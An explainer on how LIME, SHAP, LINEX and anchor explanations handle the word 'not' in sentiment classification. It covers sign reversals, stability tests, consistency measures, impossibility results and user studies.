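Because LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, it gives the word one score, which can hide opposite uses within a text. An example is the review "not bad at first, not good later", if the classifier judges each half as the toy model would and returns the average. If all versions of the text count equally, the first "not" would score about +0.16 on its own and the second about −0.21. LIME gives them a single score of −0.05, which makes the word look almost irrelevant.

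The same averaging can give "not" opposite signs in two long reviews even if the model treats each phrase the same way in both. "Not" may get a positive score in a review with two phrases like "not bad" and one like "not good", and a negative score in a review with the proportions reversed. The signs would differ because of how often each phrase occurs, and a reader could not tell from the single scores that both reviews contain both uses.

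The remedy is to score each occurrence separately. The lime package has an option for this, but the option also replaces each removed word with a placeholder instead of closing the gap. A fair comparison should therefore use the placeholder both with and without the option. The gradient method that Dhaubhadel and colleagues used already scores each occurrence separately. In their pathology reports, the same word could support a diagnosis in one place and oppose it in another, depending on the context. To compare thousands of reports, however, they added up the weights of all occurrences of a word in each report, which loses the differences between occurrences.

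### Position and word type

An explainer may also favour certain positions in a text or certain kinds of words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, with randomly assigned classes. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 such sequences, and both models performed at about chance level. Since no position or token carried information about the class, an unbiased explainer should have given its highest attribution equally often to every position and, in these data, to every type of token.

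Kamp and colleagues measured how far six explanation methods were from an even spread across positions and types of token, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. For position, LIME scored between 0.15 and 0.24 with BERT and between 0.03 and 0.12 with ModernBERT, while the worst method, which uses the plain gradient, reached 0.66. For type of token, LIME scored between 0.03 and 0.23. Averaged over the methods, BERT showed more bias towards positions than ModernBERT in two of the three datasets and tied in the third, but ModernBERT, the newer model, showed more bias towards particular tokens in all three.

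These distances reflect bias in both the model and the explainer, because a neural network can be biased toward certain positions even when it has learned nothing. Comparing the methods on the same trained model partly separates the two. The method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for type of token, so an explanation that disagrees with all the others deserves extra suspicion. Two standard measures of faithfulness would not have revealed the problem, because they were close to zero for every method.

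The experiments recorded which token had the highest attribution, not whether its sign was right, so they don't show that position can reverse a sign. The bias they found for LIME could plausibly reverse the sign only of a word whose score is already close to zero. In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences into one text, put them in all six possible orders and checked whether the highest attribution followed a particular sentence or stayed at a particular place. Both models had learned the task, detecting statements about causes, almost perfectly. With BERT, the attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence. A practitioner can reorder the sentences of a review in the same way, as long as it still makes sense, and see whether "not" keeps its sign. If the classifier's output also changes with the order, some of the effect comes from the model.

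### Should similar sentences get similar explanations?

Many researchers go further than these tests and treat any large difference between the explanations of similar inputs as a fault in the explainer. Ju and colleagues review several such works. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that it is crucial for an explanation method to be robust to small changes in the input. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues searched for rewordings that kept a sentence's meaning and predicted class but changed its explanation. By changing fewer than 10% of the words on average, they lowered the rank correlation between the explanations by more than 20%, and concluded that LIME and a gradient method were fragile.

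Ju and colleagues call this conclusion a logic trap, because the model's reasoning may have changed along with the wording. Deep models are known to be sensitive to changes that people hardly notice, and predicting the same class for both wordings is only weak evidence that the model reasoned the same way. With two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would predict the same class half of the time.

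Researchers tested whether swapping in synonyms can change a model's reasoning without changing its prediction. They used a model whose reasoning is partly visible: its first part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and its second part predicts the sentiment from those words alone. They then replaced words with synonyms and searched for versions with the same prediction but as different a selection as possible. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences had a version whose selected words didn't overlap with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% changed, 50.5% did. An accurate explanation would have to differ between such versions, so a stability test would wrongly mark it as unreliable.

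These percentages come from a search for the worst case, on a model built to discard most of its input. They show that the reasoning can change while the prediction stays the same, but they don't measure how often the reasoning changes between ordinary sentences in an ordinary classifier.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to the input. Two inputs that differ only in the result of the first test go down different branches, so the model may apply completely different logic to them. A tree that first tests whether a review contains "bad" could treat "not" as a sign of praise in one branch and of criticism in the other. If its explanations of "not bad" and "not good" looked alike, they would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues still value stability, because explanations that change slowly are easier for people to understand, whether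 or not they are correct.

A word's change of sign between two different sentences may come from the model, since its inputs differ. But if LIME gives "not" opposite signs in two runs on the same sentence with the same settings, the change comes entirely from LIME, because the model has done nothing different. It is therefore fair to expect stability across runs. Expecting it across sentences is fair only if there is independent evidence that the model treats the sentences alike. Stability tests have sometimes failed to separate these two kinds of stability. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that the design of Sinha and colleagues' experiment may have made LIME look less stable than it is, and points to later work on the variation that LIME's own sampling causes. A fair comparison would first measure how much two explanations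 of the unchanged sentence differ, then count only the additional difference caused by a change of wording.

The two film reviews are a poor example of instability by either side's standard. Researchers who search for fragile explanations alter a sentence but require it to keep its meaning and predicted class. "This movie is not bad" and "This movie is not very good" share four words, but they have opposite meanings and the classifier put them in opposite classes.

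Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, used a more careful criterion for sentences with and without negation. They expected the explanations of two sentences to be more similar when the model made the same prediction for both. They tested this on the next-word predictions of Mistral 7B, a language model, using 267 pairs of sentences that differed in a negation, such as "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a". In 90 pairs, the model predicted the same next word for both sentences ("super" in this example). The difference in similarity between these pairs and the others was larger for their method, SyntaxShap, than for LIME and several versions of SHAP. SyntaxShap is a variant of SHAP that considers only the sets of words that the sentence's grammatical structure allows.

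The criterion requires similar explanations only where the outputs agree, which is more sensible than requiring them everywhere. But it assumes that equal outputs are evidence of equal reasoning, which Ju and colleagues reject. The comparison also left out the negation words, because the two lists of scores had to be the same length. The test therefore shows how a negation changes the scores of the surrounding words, but not which sign "not" receives.

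In a smaller test that did look at negation words, Amara and colleagues picked out 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B seemed to ignore the negation, for instance by continuing "A father is not a" with "father". A person would expect "not" to have little importance there, but SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of these cases. Amara and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's reasoning differs from ours, since SyntaxShap's explanations had scored best for faithfulness on these data. The ranking could also be a product of the method. Deleting "not" and comparing the probability of "father" with and without it would help to decide. If the probability hardly changes, the model does ignore the word in that sentence, and the ranking is misleading.

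### LINEX and agreement between signs

Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) introduce LINEX, a method that favours stable signs, in *Locally Invariant Explanations*. They want a feature to have the same sign in explanations of nearby cases, a property they call unidirectionality. They give the example of loan applications, where it makes little sense to advise one applicant to increase their salary to get a loan and to advise another with a very similar profile to reduce theirs.

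To measure it, they take m explanations that each score the same d features. These can be explanations of one example with different neighbourhoods, or of several nearby examples. For each feature, they add +1 for every positive score and −1 for every negative one, ignore the sign of the total, and divide by m. The average over all features is the sign agreement:

Υ = (1/(m·d)) × Σᵢ | Σⱼ sign(wᵢⱼ) |

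Here wᵢⱼ is the score of feature i in explanation j. A word with four positive scores and one negative score contributes |4 − 1|/5 = 0.6. The word "not" has one positive and one negative score in the two film reviews, so it contributes 0, the worst possible value, even if both explanations are accurate.

LINEX starts with altered copies of one example, as LIME does, then samples them at random with replacement to form two or more overlapping neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood acts as a player in a game and has its own coefficient for every word. A word's final score is the sum of the players' coefficients for it. The players take turns, and each sets its own coefficients so that the sum fits the copies in its neighbourhood as well as possible. Each player's coefficients must stay between −γ and γ, and another constraint keeps the number of words in the explanation small.

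Suppose there are two players and γ is 0.5. For some word, a score of +0.3 best fits player A's copies, and a score of −0.1 best fits player B's. Player A starts with +0.3, and player B answers with −0.4 to bring the sum to −0.1. Player A would need +0.7 to bring the sum back to +0.3 but has to stop at +0.5, and player B then stops at −0.5. Neither can improve its position, so the word's score is 0. If player B had preferred +0.1 instead, player A would still end at +0.5, player B would settle at −0.4, and the score would be +0.1.

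Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, with two neighbourhoods, LINEX returns zero if the best scores in the two have opposite signs, and the score closer to zero if they have the same sign. With an odd number of neighbourhoods, it returns the median. With a larger even number, it applies the same rule to the two middle scores. The proof assumes that the features vary independently in the copies. LIME's text sampler breaks this assumption, so the theorem does not strictly apply when LINEX uses that sampler.

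Across five datasets, LINEX beat the competing methods in 21 of 40 comparisons and lost in 5. On a small table of flower measurements, with the same kind of random copies, LINEX's sign agreement was 0.802, compared with 0.646 for LIME. The only text dataset was a set of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. In the table below, infidelity is the average gap between the classifier's output for a review and the surrogate model's, so lower is better. MeLIME is a variant of LIME that, for text, replaces words with similar ones.

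| Method | Infidelity | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.079 | not measured |
| LINEX with LIME's kind of copies | 0.069 | not measured |
| MeLIME | 0.029 | 0.999 |
| LINEX with MeLIME's kind of copies | 0.053 | 1.000 |

With realistic copies, LINEX's sign agreement was 0.001 higher than MeLIME's, but its surrogate model fitted the classifier less closely. LIME has no sign agreement score because, with random copies, the explanations of neighbouring reviews use different features. The text experiment therefore can't show whether LINEX makes LIME's signs more consistent.

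The near-tie probably occurred because the classifier was a naive Bayes model, which gives each word a fixed amount of evidence for or against a class and adds up the amounts. Apart from possible TF-IDF scaling effects in very short texts, a word pushes such a model in the same direction in every review, so there was almost no sign change to remove. A fair test of LINEX on negation would need a classifier that can tell "not bad" from "not good".

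Even with such a classifier, LINEX would give "not" opposite signs in the two reviews, because it never compares one sentence with the other. All of its neighbourhoods for "not bad" come from copies of "not bad". In the toy model, with every version counted equally, the best-fitting score for "not" in each of them would be about +0.325, and LINEX would return roughly that. For "not good", the best-fitting score in each would be about −0.425.

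Someone could change the method to use one neighbourhood from each sentence. The scores of +0.325 and −0.425 have opposite signs, so the two-player rule would return zero, which would hide the negation just as the score of −0.03 from the merged neighbourhoods did. Adding a third sentence would make the result depend on the choice of examples. For example, adding "not great", with a score of −0.40, would make the median −0.40, which has the wrong sign for "not bad".

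A zero can be useful to a loan applicant as advice not to rely on a feature whose effect changes direction nearby. Dhurandhar and colleagues also report that experts at a financial institution agreed with LINEX's attributions, especially their signs, for 913 of 1,000 invoices that a fraud detection model had examined. In those settings people have good reason to expect a feature to work in one direction, which they don't expect of the word "not". In text, LINEX is better suited to the problem of too few copies. If resampled neighbourhoods of one sentence give a word opposite signs, the data don't support either sign, so zero is a reasonable score.

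## How far does one explanation apply beyond its own sentence?

Someone who has seen LIME's scores for "not bad" may want to predict how the classifier will label another review. In the toy model, the surrogate for "not bad" was 0.2875, plus 0.325 if the text contains "not", plus 0.025 if it contains "bad". If a reader applies this sum to the model's five non-empty texts and counts words without a score as zero, it gives the right class for "bad" and "not bad" and the wrong one for "not", "good" and "not good". Its precision, the share of these predictions that are right, is 40%. Its coverage is 100% because it gives a prediction for any text. The rule "if a text contains both 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive" has a precision of 100% but covers only one of the five texts.

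LIME's output contains no warning against the three wrong predictions. It lists coefficients but not the region where they hold, and "local" could refer to several different regions.

### What counts as nearby

LIME measures distance in deleted words, so its neighbourhood of "This movie is not bad" includes "This movie is bad" but not "This film is not bad", which most readers would consider much closer in meaning.

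Distance could depend on meaning instead. *Which LIME should I trust?* lists a variant, SS-LIME, that replaces words with others of similar meaning, so its neighbourhood could include "This film is not bad". But the numerical representations that programs use to compare meanings often place "good" and "bad" close together, because the two words occur in similar contexts. "Not good" might therefore count as a near neighbour of "not bad".

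Another variant in the same survey, US-LIME, concentrates on copies near the classifier's decision boundary, where the probability is close to 0.5. In the toy model, that would favour the empty text (0.50) and "not" (0.40) over "bad" (0.10). The resulting scores describe what changes a prediction from one class to the other, which may differ from a word's average effect.

Two sentences can also count as near each other if the model processes them in the same way. Someone needs to know whether it does before applying one sentence's explanation to the other, but LIME can't measure this because it has access only to the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues added in 2018 that even if a model is nearly linear around a sentence, people may misjudge the distance to another sentence and apply the explanation where it doesn't hold.

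Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that no choice of neighbourhood solves this problem in general. They showed that eight explanation methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. Even the best possible weighted sum makes some error on its worst input. They proved that any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a worst error at least as large as that sum's in some other neighbourhood.

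For the six texts of the toy model, this smallest possible worst error is 0.375. The weighted sum that achieves it gives "not" a weight of zero, so it returns 0.475 for both "bad" and "not bad" and 0.525 for both "good" and "not good". The surrogate for "not bad" is off by 0.2125 on each of its own four texts, but by 0.46 on "not good" and 0.61 on "good". If the model is itself a weighted sum, the smallest worst error is zero and one explanation can apply to every text.

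Han and colleagues also compared the methods on neural networks trained on tables of numbers. Methods that switch features off, such as LIME and SHAP, did best when the test switched features off, and some gradient methods did best when the test added small random changes. Ju and colleagues had found the same pattern for text. As far as Han and colleagues know, LIME's implementations don't hold any copies back for testing when they fit the surrogate, so the surrogate may fit a small set of copies too closely. A practitioner can check this by fitting the surrogate to 4,000 copies and testing it on another 1,000, but this check covers only fragments of the same sentence.

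### Simulated users

The theorem doesn't show how often an explanation fails on the cases people meet in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues measured this in 2018 with simulated users, comparing LIME with anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. A search builds the rule by adding conditions one at a time until it reaches a required precision, here 95%.

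The researchers used three tables of data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether police will rearrest a released prisoner, and whether a loan will go bad. For each table, they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They explained predictions from one part of the data and tested the simulated users on another.

One simulated user applied every LIME explanation to every test case. A more cautious one used an explanation only when its weighted sum gave a probability above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold by looking at the test answers, so that this user's precision matched that of the anchors. A real user could not do this. All figures are percentages, and coverage is the share of test cases to which an average explanation applies:

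| Data and model | Precision: anchors | Precision: LIME applied everywhere | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: cautious LIME user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
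| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Someone who applies LIME everywhere is wrong in 19% to 34% of cases, which supports the warning about "not". But the two precision columns cover different cases, with LIME's covering the whole test set and those for anchors covering between 1.1% and 28.6% of it. A user of anchors who had to answer every question about the first model, and tossed a coin whenever the rule didn't apply, would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 81% for LIME.

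At equal precision, the cautious LIME user covered more cases than the anchors in five of the nine comparisons, so LIME's scores often contain enough information for predictions about other cases. But the scores don't include a threshold for deciding when to stop applying them, and the thresholds in this experiment ranged from 67% to 91%.

The data may also have suited anchors. In their 2016 workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues called the income and hospital readmission data "good conditions" for anchors, because the models behaved simply over much of the input space. A few simple rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the readmission data. Text has far more features, and a rule about two particular words applies to few reviews.

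### Students

The same 2018 paper describes a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and rearrest data, they looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then two. They predicted the model's output for ten new cases before the first explanation and after each round. They also predicted how another model would answer questions about two pictures. They were told to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Coverage here is the share of questions they answered, and precision is the share of those answers that were right.

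| Students had seen | Income: precision / coverage | Rearrest: precision / coverage | Picture 1: precision / coverage | Picture 2: precision / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
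| Two LIME explanations | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | not tested | not tested |

The first picture gives the clearest evidence that LIME can mislead. After one LIME explanation, the students were confident enough to answer 71.5% of the questions, up from 39.8%, but the share they got right fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. With an anchor, they answered slightly fewer than the original 39.8% and got 93.0% of those right.

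The other columns are less one-sided. One LIME explanation did as well as one anchor on the rearrest data (98.1% against 97.8%), and two did slightly better than two anchors on the income data (89.9% against 87.4%). These differences are too small to mean much, since each figure for the tabular data comes from only about 13 students. The drop from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second LIME explanation of the rearrest model is harder to dismiss. A second explanation can make a user's predictions worse, even if it is true, when the user doesn't know which of the two applies.

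The option of answering "I don't know" favours explanations that apply to few cases. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the approximate share of all questions that students answered correctly, and LIME led on this measure in all six comparisons. After one explanation on the income data, the share was 61% for LIME and 43% for anchors, but the LIME users also answered 28% of the questions wrongly and the anchor users none. Anchors are better where a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction. They also saved time. On the income data, students took 13.0 seconds per prediction after one anchor and 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation.

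None of these tests involved sentiment. The "not" example motivates the 2018 paper, but its user studies don't show how often people would make the mistake in film reviews.

### A test that included film reviews

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on film reviews with a design that corrected several weaknesses of earlier studies. The 32 undergraduates had to predict the model's output for every case, so rules that apply to few cases gained no advantage. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases by whether the model was right. Otherwise, participants could appear to understand the model when they had only read the review and guessed its true sentiment.

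In half of the design, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the output for new inputs, saw the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the other half, they saw an input with its prediction and explanation, and had to predict what the model would do with an edited version. The table combines both kinds of test and shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

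| | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Change with anchors | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |

Only LIME's improvement on the income data is statistically significant. For film reviews, the intervals include anything from a gain of about ten points to a loss of about eight, so the results don't show which method helps more. They do provide some evidence that the advantage of anchors in the 2018 study doesn't carry over to sentiment when people must answer every question. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them, so the 2018 poll in which 21 of 26 students preferred anchors is also weaker evidence that anchors help.

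*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) later reproduced LIME's lead in a simulation. After learning from 16 cases, a program predicted a model's output with 94.2% accuracy using LIME, 89.2% using anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. But the program was given the explanation of each case it predicted. LIME's scores for a case largely reveal the model's output for that case, so the result is weak evidence of how well an explanation applies to other cases.

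People can also misread the scores within a single sentence. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 people sentences from Wikipedia, with each word coloured by its importance to a model. The colours came from either SHAP scores or random numbers. The colour of neighbouring words changed how important a word seemed, and the effect depended on whether the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York". Participants rated only importance, so the study didn't test how people interpret signs or apply scores to other sentences. Still, a reader who sees "not" and "bad" coloured separately may misjudge the scores LIME gave them.

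### Consistency and sufficiency

User studies mix the quality of an explanation with the skill of the person reading it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that need no human reader. Let x be the explained input and x′ another input, drawn at random from those that occur in practice:

consistency of x = probability that x′ gets the same prediction as x, given that x′ has the same explanation

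sufficiency of x = probability that x′ gets the same prediction as x, given that the explanation of x applies to x′

In their example, a program names the landscape in a photograph. It labels one picture "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency concerns the other pictures that the program also explains with "contains a zebra". Sufficiency concerns every picture that contains a zebra, even if the program explains its label by a baobab tree.

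An anchor's sufficiency is its precision on real inputs, because anyone can check whether the rule applies. When two anchors with different predictions apply to the same case, at least one is wrong about that case. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the 2018 experiments on the three tabular datasets and found such overlapping rules for every dataset and model.

Sufficiency has no definite value for LIME, because a list such as "'not' +0.325, 'bad' +0.025" doesn't specify which texts it applies to. If it applies to every text that contains "not", its sufficiency in the toy model is one in three, since only "not bad" is positive among "not", "not bad" and "not good". If it applies only to texts with both words, its sufficiency is 1, but the explanation is then an anchor. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore examine only consistency for LIME and SHAP.

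SHAP is perfectly consistent, meaning that two inputs with the same list of scores must have the same prediction. This is because the scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline that is the same for every input. In the toy model, any other text with the same scores as "not bad" would also have an output of 0.85.

LIME has no such guarantee, because its scores need not add up to the prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues show a failure with a model that returns class 1 if two numbers have the same sign and class 0 otherwise. The predictions for (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) differ, but in both cases LIME gives the first number no importance and the second a score of +0.44.

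The explanations match because each gives scores for the predicted class, which is class 1 for one input and class 0 for the other. If both gave scores for class 1, the second number would score +0.44 in one explanation and −0.44 in the other. As in the film reviews, the sign would change because one feature determines whether another counts for or against a class.

A method can be perfectly consistent even if a word's score changes sign between sentences. Consistency constrains predictions only for inputs with identical explanations. SHAP's scores for "not good" are −0.425 and +0.075, which differ from those for "not bad", so consistency does not constrain the predictions for these two inputs. A method that gave every input a unique explanation would be perfectly consistent but useless for predicting anything new.

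This also makes consistency hard to measure. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate it from a sample, and an explanation that occurs only once counts as zero because there is nothing to compare it with. They trained a linear sentiment classifier on film reviews and compared four ways of highlighting words. On samples of 1,000 reviews, they obtained these averages:

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
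|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest coefficient in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The words in an anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Highlighting all words has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 by definition, so the zeros in the last row come entirely from the estimator. The estimator also lowers the figures for anchors by an unknown amount, so an estimated sufficiency of 0.61 doesn't prove that anchors are wrong in 39% of the reviews they cover. The experiment also can't show how any of these explanations handles negation, because the classifier was linear.

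On tabular data, unrounded SHAP scores had estimated consistencies of 0.03 or less, even though the true value is provably 1. Rounding the scores to one decimal place made more explanations match and raised the estimate to 0.95 on the income data, compared with 0.77 for LIME under the same rounding. When the researchers kept only the signs of the scores, LIME reached 0.77 and SHAP 0.68, but both fell to 0.02 on a small table of heart patients. A pattern of signs is therefore a usable summary for some datasets, but in others it is so specific to each case that it almost never recurs.

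The results also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). An explanation method tested on film reviews may therefore perform differently on restaurant reviews, even with the same classifier.

### What an attribution can reveal about the model

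An attribution can leave the effect of a word uncertain even in its own sentence. Suppose SHAP explains a prediction of 0.60 for "not bad" with a baseline of 0.50 and a score of +0.05 for each word. Two different models fit this explanation exactly:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (no words) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| not | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| not bad | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers model A's output by 0.50 and raises model B's by 0.30. A reader can't tell from the positive score which will happen.

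Larger scores are more informative. Because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, any model with the same baseline, prediction and SHAP scores for "not bad" as the toy model must have its prediction fall by between 0.15 and 0.85 when "not" is removed. The reader can infer the direction of the change but not its size, and can infer nothing about "not good".

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and in a model without interactions each feature must get the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, but LIME lacks the first, so the theorem doesn't cover LIME.

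The theorem concerns a reader who uses the scores to test a hypothesis, such as whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. A reader who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin is right half the time, whichever answer is correct. The theorem states that no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination of the two success rates. The proof constructs pairs of models that have the same attribution for the feature but behave in opposite ways near the input.

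This worst-case result assumes that the possible models include many functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do, and that a feature can take a continuous range of values. A word that is either present or absent doesn't meet the second condition, but models A and B show that the same ambiguity can arise with words.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem occurs in ordinary models. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve in at least a quarter of cases. In experiments with neural networks on tables and images, SHAP predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output about as well as guessing. LIME and gradient methods did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The experiments didn't include text.

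Their alternative is to choose a specific question and run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. The four-sentence test of "not" in the film reviews does this. Each comparison applies to one sentence, so covering more sentences takes more runs, but no step requires interpreting a score.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation adds if the user already knows the prediction. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that match the prediction. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that these models could produce on a random sample of other cases.

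By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth and informative about trees whose depth has a known limit. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other cases and still have the required SHAP scores. Anchors with less than perfect precision are also uninformative about trees of unlimited depth, because all the sampled cases could be exceptions to the rule. An anchor with perfect precision is informative, because the model makes the same prediction for every case the rule covers.

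The definition is strict, and the theorem concerns what a user can rule out, not how often a prediction succeeds. If an anchor has 95% precision on the population, a user who applies it to randomly drawn cases it covers will still be right 95% of the time.

The proofs also concern tables of numbers, and one of the results clearly doesn't carry over to words. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can be uninformative even about additive models, because if a model can be arbitrarily irregular, the effect of an age of 40 can't be used to infer the effect of an age of 50. A word is only ever present or absent, so if the user knows that a text classifier is additive, one SHAP score for "not" is enough to infer its effect in other sentences. How far a user can apply an explanation therefore depends on what they already know about the model, and LIME's output doesn't include that knowledge.

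### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. It is a proposal from July 2026, not an agreed standard. For a LIME explanation of "This movie is not bad", an author could fill it in like this:

| What the checklist asks for | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | The LSTM, its training data and the probability of "positive" |
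| Features and display | Distinct words, with signed scores for the largest few |
| Baseline or reference | The text with the missing words deleted |
| Perturbation distribution | Random deletion, with a bandwidth of 0.25 |
| Sampling design | 5,000 random copies |
| Mathematical properties | The scores need not add up to the prediction |
| Approximation and randomness | The random seed and the spread of scores over repeated runs |
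| Sanity check | Scores for the same network with random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | The fall in output after deleting the top words, and the change in scores after small edits |
| Known failure modes | Ungrammatical copies and interactions between words |

The entry on the perturbation distribution defines what it means for a word to be absent and which copies of the sentence count as local. Without it, two authors could report opposite signs for "not" and be unable to tell whether their models or their settings differed. The sanity check catches explanations that don't depend on what the model has learned, because they would look much the same for a network with random weights.

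The ten items don't include precision or coverage on other inputs. An author who wants readers to apply a score to new sentences could add both. For "not", one suitable measure is how often deleting the word from other reviews moves the output in the direction its reported sign implies. In the toy model, "not" has a positive score in "not bad", but deleting it raises the output for the only other texts that contain it, "not" and "not good", so the positive sign would be wrong for both.

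## Do if-then rules solve the problem?

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors in 2018 to clear up the confusion over "not". Their anchor for "This movie is not bad" is the rule "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the prediction is positive". For the other review, it is "if 'not' and 'good' are both present, the prediction is negative". The two rules are compatible, and neither gives "not" a separate score that could change sign. Each rule also shows which texts it applies to, which LIME's coefficients don't. But the search for an anchor tests rules only on altered copies of one sentence, and the result can depend heavily on how the software makes those copies.

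### What counts as an anchor

Let x be the sentence, A a set of words in it, and z a random altered copy of x. Two probabilities describe the rule:

precision of A = probability that z gets the same class as x, given that z contains every word in A

coverage of A = probability that z contains every word in A

A is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the widest coverage. Precision and coverage are both probabilities over altered copies of x, so a coverage of 0.25 means a quarter of those copies, not a quarter of all reviews.

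The toy model shows why a rule containing only "not" is not precise enough. Suppose the explainer keeps each word outside the rule half of the time and otherwise swaps in a similar word, and the model treats every other adjective like either "good" or "bad". For "not good", which the model classifies as negative, every copy keeps "not", but half of the copies replace "good". If a third of the replacements are critical words like "bad", one copy in six reads like "not bad" and is classified as positive. The precision of the rule is then 83%, which is too low. It is also 83% for "not bad", which the model classifies as positive, if a third of the replacements are words of praise. Adding the adjective to the rule raises the precision to 100% in both cases.

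### How the search finds a rule

A sentence with 20 words has more than a million possible rules, so the search can't test them all. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every copy, and tries adding each word in turn. It keeps the most precise candidates, extends each by another word, and continues until a rule reaches the required precision.

Estimating precision takes the most computation, because every altered copy means another run of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues use an algorithm called KL-LUCB, designed for problems like finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play runs the classifier on one altered copy that contains the rule's words. The play wins if the classifier gives the copy the original class. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible precisions for each rule. At each step, it samples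 copies for the rule with the highest estimated precision and for the rival whose range reaches highest. It stops when the rival can't be better by more than a small tolerance. It therefore tests few copies for rules that are clearly bad.

The following counts for "This movie is not bad" are invented. The ranges use a standard bound with 95% confidence on each side. The real algorithm's ranges are somewhat wider because it compares many rules at once.

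| Words in the rule | Copies still positive | Plausible precision |
|---|---|---|
| movie | 46 of 100 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| bad | 52 of 100 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| not | 78 of 100 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| not, bad | 98 of 100 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| not, bad (more copies) | 392 of 400 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

"Not" is the best single word, but even the top of its precision range is below 0.95, so the search adds another word. After 100 copies, "not" and "bad" together look precise enough, but their true precision could still be 0.93. The search therefore draws more copies, and after 400 the whole range is above 0.95. It then stops, because a third word could only reduce the coverage.

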